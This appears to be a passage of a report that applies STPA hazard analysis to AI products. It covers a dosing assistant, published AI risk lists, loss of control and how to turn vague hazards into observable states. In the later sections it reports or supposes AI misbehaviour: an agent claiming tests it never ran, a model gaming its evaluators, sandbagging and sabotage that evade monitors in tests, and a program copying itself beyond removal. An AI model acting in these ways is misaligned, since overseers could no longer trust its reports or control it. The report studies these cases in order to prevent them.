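The assumption that refusing harms no one is doubtful, because a patient may need the drug. Suppose that a user who gets a refusal and checks elsewhere finds the right dose, but that one who acts on the refusal gives nothing. A user might also misread it as meaning that the patient needs no drug. If a frail patient who goes without the drug is also a loss, there are two more losses and no safe output:

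- With only the assistant in the system and all users admitted, all three outputs are hazards.
- With misreading excluded, the wrong dose and the refusal are hazards, and only the correct dose is safe.
- With the user inside the system, five of the nine pairs are hazards.

Thomas's formal method includes a test for this kind of conflict. A controller must give a command if withholding it would lead to a hazard, and must withhold it if giving it would lead to one. If both are true in the same context, the controller has no safe choice. The assistant is in this position when the patient is frail and the user misreads whatever appears on the screen, because a correct dose and a refusal then both cause harm. When the user acts at once without misreading, the correct dose is safe. The conflict therefore arises only when the user misreads the screen, which an analysis of the outputs alone would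 not show.

Thomas says that software can find such conflicts automatically but usually cannot resolve them. Engineers can sometimes rank the hazards and accept the lesser one. In his nuclear plant example, closing a valve on the main steam line is normally the safe response to a ruptured steam generator tube. If other support systems are also inadequate, he assumes that leaving the valve open may be better because it keeps as much cooling as possible, and he asks for experts to review that choice. But he thinks the best solutions usually change the design so that neither hazard arises. For the dosing assistant, this might mean a display that users cannot easily misread.

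### When every useful output is a hazard

The first row of the table is an example of a more general problem. If the boundary is narrow and the analyst allows for every conceivable environment, any output that could lead to a loss when someone uses it is a hazard. For a system that gives people information, that may be every useful output. Someone could misread a correct dose, follow accurate directions in a snowstorm, or use a good summary of a drug's side effects to cause harm.

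A narrow boundary works for the nuclear plant because the plant can generate power without releasing radioactive material, so no wind can carry any to the city. The dosing assistant has no equivalent safe state, because a dose is useful only if someone acts on it, and some people may make mistakes when they do.

Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to be something to prevent, which conflicts with calling every useful output a hazard. An assistant prevented from giving correct doses as well as wrong ones could only refuse, and there would be no reason to build it. The analyst can therefore use the requirement to take the correct dose off the list, just as it removes "aircraft in flight". The wrong dose is then the only hazard, as in the second row, where the analyst excluded misreading.

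The two lists are identical, but for different reasons. In the second row, the analyst makes a claim about users that someone can check. Applying the requirement involves no claim about users. The assistant has to give correct doses, so correct doses come off the list however often nurses misread them. A frail patient could still die after a misread dose, and no constraint on the assistant would address that.

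For aircraft, the solution was to define the hazard more precisely, as being too close together. The same approach could work for the assistant if some ways of writing a dose are easier to misread than others. The hazard would then be a dose in an ambiguous format, which the designers could prevent. But this works only if the analyst accepts that users can read a clear format correctly. If the worst case includes a user who misreads everything, or one who means harm, a clearly written dose is a hazard too.

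The analyst therefore has to limit the worst case or bring the user inside the boundary, and the second option helps only if the designers can influence what users do. Either way, the analysis depends on what the analyst assumes about users. Leveson and Thomas say that a system's specification should record which things the designers control and which belong to the environment they assume. The assistant's specification might record the assumption that nurses sometimes act without checking but do not misread a dose written in full with its units. The designers could test this by watching nurses use the assistant on a busy ward. The NTSB called for more robust methods of validating such assumptions about pilots.

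## Which entries on AI hazard lists are causes, failures or losses instead?

The dosing example had a boundary and an agreed loss, so it was clear what counted as a hazard. Published lists of AI dangers often have neither, and may put a type of crime, a weakness in a model and a lack of regulation side by side. Leveson and Thomas describe four common mistakes in writing hazards, which provide a way to sort the entries.

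### Four common mistakes

Some people list causes, such as "engine failure" or "operator is distracted", as hazards. The wording of a hazard should be general enough to cover technical faults, design errors, flawed requirements and human mistakes.

Others list failures, in which a part or function departs from its specification. Engineers who learned older methods often start by looking for failures, but the specification itself can be wrong. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, and Leveson and Thomas point out that an analysis of purely technical failures may omit such crashes.

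Some safety engineers count certain failures as hazards. *What is System Safety?*, a textbook chapter, defines a hazard as a set of circumstances that precedes an accident, and counts ruptured brake lines as one. It still distinguishes failures from hazards. A fuel-injection problem that reduces an engine's power is a failure but generally not dangerous, while a car going too fast for the conditions is a hazard even though nothing has failed. On this view, analysts have some choice about which precursors to list, as long as they include at least one for every possible accident. They could list ruptured brake lines, but they would need another hazard to cover a car that skids on ice with working brakes.

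Another mistake is to use "unsafe" or a similar word in the hazard itself. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" doesn't specify which flights are unsafe. Leveson and Thomas have seen people write hazards like this, then struggle with the rest of the analysis and miss important cases. They also warn against "unintended" and "accidental". AI lists often use "harmful" and "inappropriate", which cause the same problem.

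The last mistake is to write too many hazards. A list much longer than the usual seven to ten is hard to review, and gaps in it are harder to notice. Detail belongs in the later steps of the analysis. Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an AI coding agent working inside the company that developed it. They listed eight hazards and then identified 22 unsafe control actions. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which proved too detailed to work with, so they used a second copy of the model to group them into about 30.

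### A test for sorting entries

The following test is original to this report and assumes that the analyst has already decided which system the list is about. The analyst asks the questions in order, and the first "yes" decides the label.

1. Would a stakeholder regard this as a harm even if nothing further happened? Then it is a **loss**.
2. Does it only say what a text is about? Then it is a **topic of content**.
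3. Does it only say what the system is able to do? Then it is a **capability**.
4. Does it describe one part of the system, or something outside the system, that helps bring about a dangerous state? Then it is a **cause**. If a part isn't doing its specified job, the cause is a **failure**.
5. Does it describe a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, and that the system can avoid while doing its job? Then it is a **hazard**.

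The analyst should also cross out words such as "unsafe" and "harmful" and check whether the entry still describes something a person could look for.

Capabilities are the hardest to classify. The ability to write working attack code meets two of the three criteria for a hazard, since it will contribute to a loss if the wrong person uses the model. It usually fails the third, that designers want to prevent it, because the model can use the same skill to find and repair security flaws. But designers could reasonably list an ability as a hazard if their product has no use for it, such as a customer-service chatbot's knowledge of how to culture a pathogen.

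Whether an entry is a hazard or a cause can also depend on the system boundary. *What is System Safety?* lists hazards for a car's communications bus, the shared line that the brakes, steering and suspension use to exchange messages. One is a lost message, which is a hazard if the system is the bus, because it is a state of the bus, but a cause if the system is the whole car. For example, the suspension might not receive the command to stiffen when the car brakes in a corner. Similarly, "the model states a wrong dose" can count as a hazard for the company that built the model and as a cause for the hospital that uses it.

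### Sorting the published lists

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests chatbots with AILuminate, a benchmark with twelve "hazard categories". *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists them all, from violent crimes and hate to specialised advice about elections, finance, health and law. According to the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities, MLCommons chose the word "hazard" because the categories focus on activities that are usually illegal.

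The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out commitments that AI companies can sign. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that its safety chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk" and does not cover AI systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the code separately lists types of risk by what they threaten, such as public health or fundamental rights.

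The largest collection of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, counts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them into 24 subdomains.

The table also includes a hazard from a worked example in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues. They imagine an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area.

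| Entry | List | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | MLCommons | Topic of content | A history of arms control is on this topic and harms nobody |
| Specialised advice | MLCommons | Topic of content | For a dosing assistant, giving such advice is normal operation |
| Risks to public health | EU code | Loss | Names what people could lose but nothing about the model |
| Cyber offence | EU code | Capability | Says what a model could help with, whether or not anyone uses it |
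| Harmful manipulation | EU code | Hazard, if reworded | "Harmful" is circular, but testers can check whether a model manipulates users |
| Loss of control | EU code | Disputed | Could be a loss, a hazard or a cause, depending on the definition |
| Unequal performance across groups | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Hazard | The system's accuracy depends on who a person is, which can harm people when decisions rely on it |
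| Environmental harm | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Loss | The harm has already happened |
| Governance failure | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Cause | Weak regulation is outside the AI system but makes several hazards more likely |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Capability | Harm also needs a malicious person, a misaligned system or a failure |
| Lack of capability or robustness | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Failure | The system works unreliably, which is dangerous only in some uses |
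| Overreliance and unsafe use | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Cause | Describes users' behaviour, and "unsafe" does not say which uses |
| Unidentified bombing threat | Barrett and colleagues | Hazard, if reworded | The plotters are outside the system, whose own part is failing to flag their messages |

Only one of these thirteen entries is a hazard as written, so an analyst can't copy most of them directly into a hazard analysis. This isn't necessarily a fault in the lists, because the EU code and the MIT repository call their entries risks, and neither follows Leveson's method.

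The MIT repository is also less consistent than its description suggests. Slattery writes that the subdomains classify risks by their effects, and a separate scheme classifies them by who or what causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and when they occur. But the subdomains include weak regulation and dangerous capabilities, which are not effects.

### Is loss of control a harm or a hazard?

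Barrett and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether losing control of an AI is a harm. They cite Francesca Gomez, who counts it as a harm in itself, like financial loss or loss of life. She considers it a psychological harm that people should prevent whatever else follows. The more common view is that loss of control leads to a hazardous state. Someone whose well-being depends on a system that nobody controls any more is in danger, but may not yet have been harmed.

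Gomez's view is compatible with Leveson's method, because stakeholders who can list a ruined reputation as a loss can also list loss of control. The psychological argument for listing loss of control seems weak, because people who don't know they have lost control of a system are not distressed by it, though they may have lost something important. A better argument is that people value being able to decide what happens to them.

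Loss of control is arguably a hazard because control can lapse without anyone being hurt. If a company can't stop an agent for ten minutes and then succeeds, Leveson would call that an incident. Listing the lapse as a hazard prompts designers to prevent it, detect it and recover from it. Barrett and colleagues also write that control often weakens gradually, as organisations become complacent or their beliefs about a system become outdated, until some event exposes the weakness. In Leveson's formula, the weakened control would be the hazard.

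In the theory behind STPA, loss of control can also be a cause. Barrett and colleagues explain that when a system with controls breaks its safety constraints, it does so because control has been lost. On this account, an aircraft that comes too close to another is in a hazardous state because someone or something lost control of the distance between them.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define loss of control. The EU code, which Barrett and colleagues quote, refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is closer to a hazard, because people could regain that ability. The definition also lists possible sources, including deception and self-replication, which are causes. The International AI Safety Report, which they also quote, describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". That is closer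 to a loss, because by then it may be too late for the designers to do much.

Even a permanent loss of control may not cause further harm. For example, a program might keep copying itself between computers so that nobody can remove every copy, but do nothing else. Some people would call this a loss and others would not. Leveson's method lets the stakeholders decide, but they have to do so before the analysis begins, because their decision determines which earlier states count as hazards.

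Carlucci and colleagues treat loss of control as both a hazard and a loss. Their definition describes a hazard, a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. But their list of losses includes losing "human agency or control" over the company's infrastructure or code. One of the hazards linked to this loss is that the company can't safely shut the AI down or undo its work. If that happens, the company has already lost much of its control over its code, so the hazard and the loss are nearly the same. The handbook has the same overlap, with a drone's failure to complete its surveillance mission as a hazard and "loss of mission" as the corresponding loss.

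### Safeguards that do not match the model

Carlucci and colleagues use hazard H-4 as their main example: "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". Safeguards are parts of the system, so H-4 might seem to describe a cause.

The main argument for calling it a hazard is that it describes a relation between two parts, the model and the safeguards, and both are inside the boundary the analysts drew around the whole company. Each can work as designed while the two together are dangerous, as with the Mars Polar Lander's legs and software. Leveson and Thomas also allow a hazard to mention part of a system, since one of their examples is the loss of an aircraft's "airframe integrity".

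H-4 can also arise in many ways, as a hazard should, including two that the entry "Monitoring software crashes" would not cover. A company may install a new model overnight while its monitoring still suits the old one. It may also grant exceptions and remove alerts over several months until the safeguards are too weak for a model that hasn't changed.

The argument against counting the mismatch as a hazard is that safeguards exist to prevent a dangerous state, so a mismatch only explains how that state could arise. For example, "the brakes are too weak for the aircraft" gives one reason why the aircraft might be unable to stop. The equivalent dangerous state for the coding agent would be that it can make changes nobody detects or reverses in time.

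An earlier paper by Barrett and colleagues supports this objection. It includes almost the same condition among its loss scenarios. Someone underestimates an AI's capabilities, the safeguards suit a weaker system, and the AI goes beyond what anyone has checked. Sean Fillingham helped write both papers. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the mistaken belief causes the mismatch between safeguards and capabilities, and the mismatch makes harm more likely. But the earlier paper treats this whole sequence as a cause, while the later one calls the mismatch a hazard.

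The wording of H-4 has other problems. "Do not match" includes safeguards that are stricter than necessary, but the constraint that Carlucci and colleagues derive from it requires safeguards to "match or exceed" the model's capabilities. They link H-4 to 18 of their 22 unsafe control actions, including an engineer shutting down an agent that is working normally, which may be a nuisance but doesn't leave the company underprotected. They also link it to the agent not writing code after a valid request. With so many links, H-4 does little to distinguish one danger from another.

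"Actual capabilities" is also difficult to check, because a company knows only the capabilities it has measured. Barrett and colleagues note that a model might conceal some of its abilities during testing.

H-4 probably fits best as a sub-hazard. Leveson and Thomas find sub-hazards by asking what the designers need to control to prevent a broader hazard. For the aircraft on the ground, one answer was its deceleration, and for an agent whose changes nobody can stop in time, one is how well the safeguards fit the model. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly arrive at different hazards, and offer theirs as one defensible application of the method.

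### What a wrong label costs

Listing a cause as a hazard can hide other causes. According to Carlucci and colleagues, most existing frameworks focus on loss of control caused by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The researchers used a second method, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine, and found four ways control could weaken even if the model has no such aims. In one, staff remove alerts that have never caught a real problem, while reviewers face more and more code. Each decision makes sense, but together they weaken every safeguard at once. Analysts who began with "misaligned model" as the hazard would have little reason to look for this. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and haven't confirmed that these patterns occur in practice.

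A badly chosen hazard can also lead to the wrong constraint. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that refuses a command because obeying would put the system in a dangerous state. If the hazard list includes "AI disobeys its operators", the resulting constraint would forbid a refusal that prevents harm. Obedience still matters because the AI's judgement may be wrong, but the list should let analysts see that obedience can conflict with preventing harm.

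Vague entries are hard to test. According to CSET, providers that sign the EU code must estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if not. Carlucci and colleagues argue that neither the EU code nor SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, defines loss of control completely enough for consistent oversight. If a company couldn't stop its agent for ten minutes, one auditor might count that as loss of control, while another might count only a permanent loss.

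Mixing labels also leads to double counting. If a criminal uses a model to write malware and steals medical records, the incident fits at least three of the subdomains that the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists: cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and compromised privacy. This doesn't matter to somebody searching the repository, but an analyst who estimated the chance of the incident at 2%, entered it under all three headings and added them up would get 6% for a single danger. Engineers add the probabilities of alternative causes when they estimate how likely a failure is, but *What is System Safety?* warns that the calculation assumes the causes are independent, which is often wrong.

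A loose hazard list does little harm if people only use it to organize things. The AILuminate categories sort more than 24,000 test prompts in each language, and MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the list as a taxonomy of hazardous prompts. Other AI models judge whether each reply breaks the benchmark's guidelines, and most grades depend on how many replies do so compared with a reference system. A chatbot gets "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating replies as the reference. Renaming the hazard categories "topics" would not change any of the grades.

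A company that used the twelve categories as the hazard list for its own product would miss some hazards. MLCommons says the benchmark covers only hazards that come directly from the content of a single reply. It leaves out those that need repeated interactions, such as bias. If the dosing assistant gave a correct dose and a nurse misread it, the reply would probably still count as good.

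## How can an AI hazard be written as a state someone can observe?

Most of the published entries in the previous section name a subject, an ability or a harm, but not the condition that would make a system dangerous. Leveson and Thomas's formula for a hazard requires that condition, along with the system and a link to losses.

Air traffic controllers can see on a radar screen that two aircraft are too close together. The three criteria for a hazard don't require it to be observable, but the constraints that apply when prevention fails do, because they depend on someone or something detecting the hazard. Leveson and Thomas's more specific hazards are closer to what an instrument can measure. From "Deceleration is insufficient upon landing" they derive a constraint that the aircraft must slow down within a certain number of seconds and at a certain rate, leaving both numbers for the engineers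 to fill in.

### What counts as a state of software

An aircraft always has a position and a speed, but it is less obvious what state a chatbot is in. In the model of Asare and colleagues, a state is just a list of variables with their values, so the analyst can choose the ones that matter to the losses. For the dosing assistant, these might be:

- an output that someone has received, such as a nurse's screen showing ten times the correct dose
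- an action the assistant has taken, such as sending that dose to the pharmacy as an order
- a permission it holds, such as being able to edit patients' charts when it only needs to read them
- a record it has changed, such as a chart that now gives the wrong weight

A wrong answer can be described as a state because the wrong dose stays in front of the nurse until somebody corrects it, and she may act on it in that time. If a filter removes the answer before she sees it, the hospital's product never enters the hazardous state, even though the model produced a wrong dose. A changed record can last much longer, and a wrong patient weight in it could distort every later dose. Permissions exist before anything has gone wrong, so they are the easiest of these to catch early.

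The constraint has to allow for the time it takes to detect a state. In Asare and colleagues' power-source example, the computer has to sense that the door is open before it can cut the power, so their model includes a short window in which the door is open and the power is still on. A hospital might require the assistant to withdraw a wrong dose within a set time, which should be shorter than the time a nurse takes to prepare the drug.

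### Four entries rewritten

The hazards below for "harmful content", "hallucination" and "deceptive model" are illustrative. The one for "excessive autonomy" comes from Carlucci and colleagues' study of a coding agent.

Removing the word "harmful" from "harmful content" leaves "content", which every chatbot produces. To turn it into a hazard, the analyst has to decide which product it is about, what the replies contain, who receives them and what loss could follow. This will produce several hazards, since a reply that helps a fraudster has little in common with one that endangers a suicidal person. For a consumer chatbot, one of them might be:

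- Hazard: The chatbot describes a method of suicide to a user who has expressed suicidal intent. [loss of life]
- Constraint: The chatbot must not describe a method of suicide to a user who has expressed suicidal intent.

The company could sample conversations and count those in which a user expressed suicidal intent and later received such a description. This count leaves out people who are suicidal but never mention it, and everything else that "harmful content" might have meant to whoever wrote the phrase.

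A model hallucinates when it makes something up and presents it as fact. Developers often measure how frequently this happens. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which supplements a document on the model's tests and safeguards, includes results on about four thousand factual questions with short answers. The October 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model hallucinated on 52% of them, against 49% for the August version. This is observable, but it isn't a hazard, because a wrong answer about a battle would count as much as one about a drug. For the dosing assistant, the analyst could write:

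- Hazard: The assistant shows a nurse a dose that differs from the hospital's dosing guide for that drug and patient. [death or injury]
- Constraint: Every dose the assistant shows must match the hospital's dosing guide for that drug and patient.

If the hospital logs each dose with the drug and the patient's details, a simple program can compare the dose with the guide. The program will miss errors in the guide and doses that match it only because someone entered the wrong weight. The hazard doesn't cover false statements about anything other than doses, or correct doses that a nurse misreads.

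"Deceptive model" is harder because it refers to what the model intends, which nobody can observe directly. Intentions show up only through outputs and actions, so the analyst has to look for a mismatch between them. For an agent that writes software, this could be:

- Hazard: The agent reports that it has tested a program when it has not. [loss of service or data]
- Constraint: The agent must not report a test that it has not run.

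To check the agent's reports, the company would need a log of the commands the agent runs, stored where the agent can't edit it. The hazard is the same whether the agent lied or made a mistake, because the untested program goes into use either way. The cause matters in STPA's fourth step, because lies and mistakes need different remedies. The rewritten entry doesn't cover reports that are true but misleading, or a model with hidden aims it hasn't yet acted on.

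OpenAI has tried to measure something closer to intention. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines "metagaming" as a model reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it, instead of only doing the task. If the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. But OpenAI can count metagaming only when the model writes such thoughts in its chain of thought, the working it produces before answering. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information there. A lower count could mean that the model was metagaming less or only writing about it less.

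The problem with "excessive autonomy" is that "excessive", like "unsafe", doesn't specify a limit. Carlucci and colleagues supply one by comparing what the AI can do with what its task requires:

- Hazard: "AI system possesses technical permissions that exceed the requirements of its assigned task". [five losses, including leaks of proprietary information and loss of control over the company's code]
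- Constraint: The company must restrict the AI's permissions to the minimum its current task requires.

They add the constraint that, when this fails, the company must detect and revoke the excess permissions before the AI uses them. If the AI has already used them and caused losses, the company must also undo the changes, for example by deleting any accounts the AI created. To check all this, the company can compare the permissions it has granted with those each task needs, and track how many exceptions it has made and how old they are.

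This version leaves out harm that an agent causes within its permissions. It also depends on somebody writing down what each task requires, and a vaguely worded task can justify almost any permission. It doesn't cover how long an agent works without supervision. Carlucci and colleagues treat that as a separate hazard, in which the AI works faster than people can detect and stop a problem. Where developers have published how long a suspicious action takes to reach a human reviewer, the delay is around 30 minutes, and an agent could delete a database in far less time.

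### What the system can know about its user

Knowing how much of a common painkiller is dangerous is useful to a pharmacist, but it could also help somebody plan an overdose. The text is the same in both cases, so the definition of the hazard has to include something about the reader. But designers can enforce a constraint only if it depends on things the system can find out. If nothing in a conversation distinguishes a suicidal person from a pharmacist, the only sure way to keep the information from the suicidal person is to refuse both.

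What the system can find out depends partly on its design. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes on signs of risk in a user's earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Without them, a worrying request in a new conversation might look ordinary.

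OpenAI tested this on difficult cases with signs of danger spread over several conversations. Safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after, so it is unclear how often the model still fails. The notes also create a hazard, because someone else might read what they record about a user's mental health. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping the notes only for a limited time.

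The GPT-6 Astra card includes a limit that comes close to fitting Leveson and Thomas's formula. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with users "known or predicted to be under 18". The system is the model, and a tester can check a conversation for romantic roleplay. The link to a loss is weaker, because OpenAI refers to heightened risks for teenagers in areas such as sexual content and emotional reliance but doesn't tie this limit to a particular loss.

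If an analyst copied the words "known or predicted" into a hazard, a romantic roleplay with a 14-year-old would not count when the system took the child for an adult. In STPA, the system's estimate of the user's age is part of its process model, and a wrong estimate is a cause of the hazard. Similarly, an aircraft that can't slow down on a wet runway is in a hazardous state even if its software registers it as still in the air.

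The hazard should therefore be a romantic roleplay with a user who is under 18, and predicting users' ages is one way to prevent it. Testers would need to measure it with users whose ages they know, because the system's logs would not show the cases where it got the age wrong. The hazard about suicidal intent doesn't have this problem because it depends on what the user wrote, which a reviewer can read whether or not the chatbot understood it.

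### When the observer is another model

A simple program can compare a dose with a guide, but deciding whether a reply encourages emotional dependence takes judgement. Companies have too many conversations for people to read, so they use language models as graders. OpenAI's main measure in the GPT-5 addendum is called "not_unsafe", which contains "unsafe", a word Leveson and Thomas warn against as circular. It is the share of replies that do not break the relevant OpenAI policy, so it is only as specific as that policy. The mental health score rose from 27% to 93% between August and October 2025. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so neither score shows how often ordinary users receive a bad reply.

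Graders' mistakes matter most when the hazard is rare. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week and 0.1% of them are hazardous. The grader misses 20% of the hazardous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

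The grader flags 1.08% of conversations, which is almost eleven times the true rate, and only 7% of its flags are correct. The flagged share is also a poor measure of progress, because it would fall only from 1.08% to 1.04% if the company halved the number of hazardous conversations.

A company that knows its grader's error rates can work back to the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

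True rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (share of hazards caught − false positive rate)

The estimated true rate is (0.01079 − 0.01) ÷ (0.8 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%. This estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the company thought the false positive rate was 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimate would be negative. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 150,000 harmless conversations. Even then, the estimated true rate could range from 0.04% to 0.16%.

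In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates every day what share of the content users view breaks its policies. They calculate that if the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. They therefore concentrate on reducing false positives, and correct the estimate once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. Experts who reviewed the false positives found that few were harmless and most were close to breaking a policy, so a high count still indicated something about users' experience.

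A grader can also miss most of what it is looking for. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on AI agents that handle transactions, the automated judge caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. It flagged nothing in one part of the data, which doesn't show how many defects there were. The correction formula doesn't solve this because, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when the grader is poor at telling good outputs from bad ones.

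Even the human judgements used to check a grader are uncertain. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental distress and agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. A grader can't have a precise error rate if experts disagree about the right answer, although they may agree more about a narrow condition, such as whether a reply describes a method of suicide.

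The harm from a false positive depends on what the company does with the flag. If the company only wants to estimate a rate, the error distorts the estimate. If it blocks every flagged conversation, the grader in the illustration would stop 800 hazardous conversations a week and interrupt almost 10,000 harmless ones. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products built on machine learning, gives suppressing correct answers as an example of an unsafe control action. For the dosing assistant, this could keep a nurse from getting a dose that a patient needs.

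### Dangers that build slowly or stay hidden

A list of observable states favours dangers that are sudden and visible. If nurses gradually stop checking the assistant's doses, the logs look normal until a wrong dose reaches a frail patient. A list of precise hazards could give a hospital false confidence, because it can log only the conditions that somebody thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes internal tests of a long-running model that revealed new kinds of failure the company's existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

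Leveson and Thomas accept that checking for the hazard itself is probably too late to prevent a loss, so they recommend also watching the assumptions that are supposed to keep the hazard from arising. They call signs that one of these assumptions is failing "leading indicators". For example, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, although ground controllers and an on-board warning system were both meant to keep them apart. Safety depended on two controllers being on duty, and on airlines training pilots to follow the on-board system if it contradicted the controllers. For some time, the Swiss control centre had not kept two controllers on duty at night, and the airline involved had long failed to provide the training. The aircraft were too close only shortly before they collided, but anyone checking these assumptions could have found the problems much earlier.

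For each indicator, Leveson and Thomas advise writing down the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. If the hospital assumes nurses check the assistant's doses, it could record how often they open the dosing guide before giving a drug, and require a second nurse to confirm each dose if that rate falls below a set level. Some checks are needed only after a particular event, such as the release of a new model version. For coding agents, Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers, how long people take to respond to an alert, and how much code each reviewer has to read.

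Sub-hazards can cover some hidden dangers. A company can't observe a model's aims, but it can test whether its monitors would notice if the model worked against it. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. An analyst could define a sub-hazard as the company using the model for work in which its monitors have failed to detect deliberate sabotage during tests. An auditor can check for this because it concerns the company's own safeguards and practices. The sub-hazard would miss any method of concealment that the testers did not try, and OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

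Someone also has to act on the indicators. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers judged in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert, meaning it could not contribute to an accident. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. Despite these explosions, the designers of a new plant assumed the catalyst was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident involving it. Leveson and Thomas therefore recommend deciding in advance who will check each assumption and what they will do if it fails.

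## How do the hazards differ for a model, a product and the society around it?

Each rewritten hazard in the previous section belonged to a finished product or to the company using one. But many AI products contain a model that another company trained, and they are used in clinics, schools or offices that neither company runs. An analyst could draw the system boundary around the model, the product or the wider setting. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a study that adapts STPA to AI, notes that the European Union's AI Act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system.

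### One assistant, three boundaries

In a hypothetical example, a county health department puts an assistant on its website during a measles outbreak to answer residents' questions about symptoms, vaccines and where to get help. The department buys access to a general-purpose model, which its developer did not train for any particular task. Department staff write the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each question, and supply their current guidance for it to draw on. They add a filter that checks the replies, a web page that displays them, and a button that connects a resident to a duty nurse.

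The losses are the same for all three boundaries. Someone who could have been protected or treated dies or falls seriously ill, or someone's private health information leaks.

When the system is the model alone, the developer draws the boundary. The developer controls the model's training and what it tells customers about the model's limits. The products customers build on the model, and the people who use them, are part of the environment, so the developer's worst case has to cover every product a customer might plausibly build.

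For the product, the health department draws the boundary. It controls the prompt, the filter, the web page, the guidance and the nurses' hours. Clinics and residents are in the environment, although the analyst may ask whether a user who acts on an answer belongs inside the boundary. The developer is also in the environment, even though its model is inside the boundary.

It is less obvious who should draw the widest boundary, around the product, the clinics, the regulators and the public. The state's health agency might do it, since it can influence clinic staffing, official guidance and the conditions on which counties buy AI products. The virus and the other websites and chatbots that residents consult would still be in the system's environment.

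| Danger | Model alone | Product | Product with clinics, regulators and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated advice | The model states measles guidance that health authorities have withdrawn | The assistant shows advice that differs from the department's current guidance | The assistant shows old advice while clinics follow the new guidance; or the assistant and the clinics both follow the old guidance |
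| Invented sources | The model cites a publication that does not exist | None | None |
| Missed emergencies | The model does not advise urgent care when a message describes an emergency | A resident describes an emergency and the page shows neither the emergency number nor the nurse button; or a resident has waited more than five minutes for a nurse | A resident with an emergency is not in contact with anyone who can help |
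| Exposed records | None | People outside the duty team can read a resident's conversation | Same as for the product |
| Full clinics | None | None | More people are waiting for urgent care than the clinics can see that day |
| Unshared faults | None | None | One county has found a fault in the model, and other counties that use it do not know |

Invented sources are on the model's list of hazards but not the product's, because the department's web page deletes any reference the model writes and adds links from the department's own list. The developer can't rely on this, because another customer might display the model's text unchanged.

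When the system boundary includes the clinics, outdated advice has to be treated as two cases. Suppose the old guidance sent people with a rash straight to a clinic, and the new guidance asks them to phone first so that staff can keep them out of the waiting room. If the clinics follow the new guidance, a receptionist may notice that patients keep arriving unannounced and tell the department. If the clinics follow the old guidance too, nobody is likely to notice. The department's own analysis would not separate these cases, because the assistant shows the same text in both. Some combinations of advice and clinic practice are harmless, since a clinic that sees everyone with a rash in a separate building can cope with patients who didn't phone.

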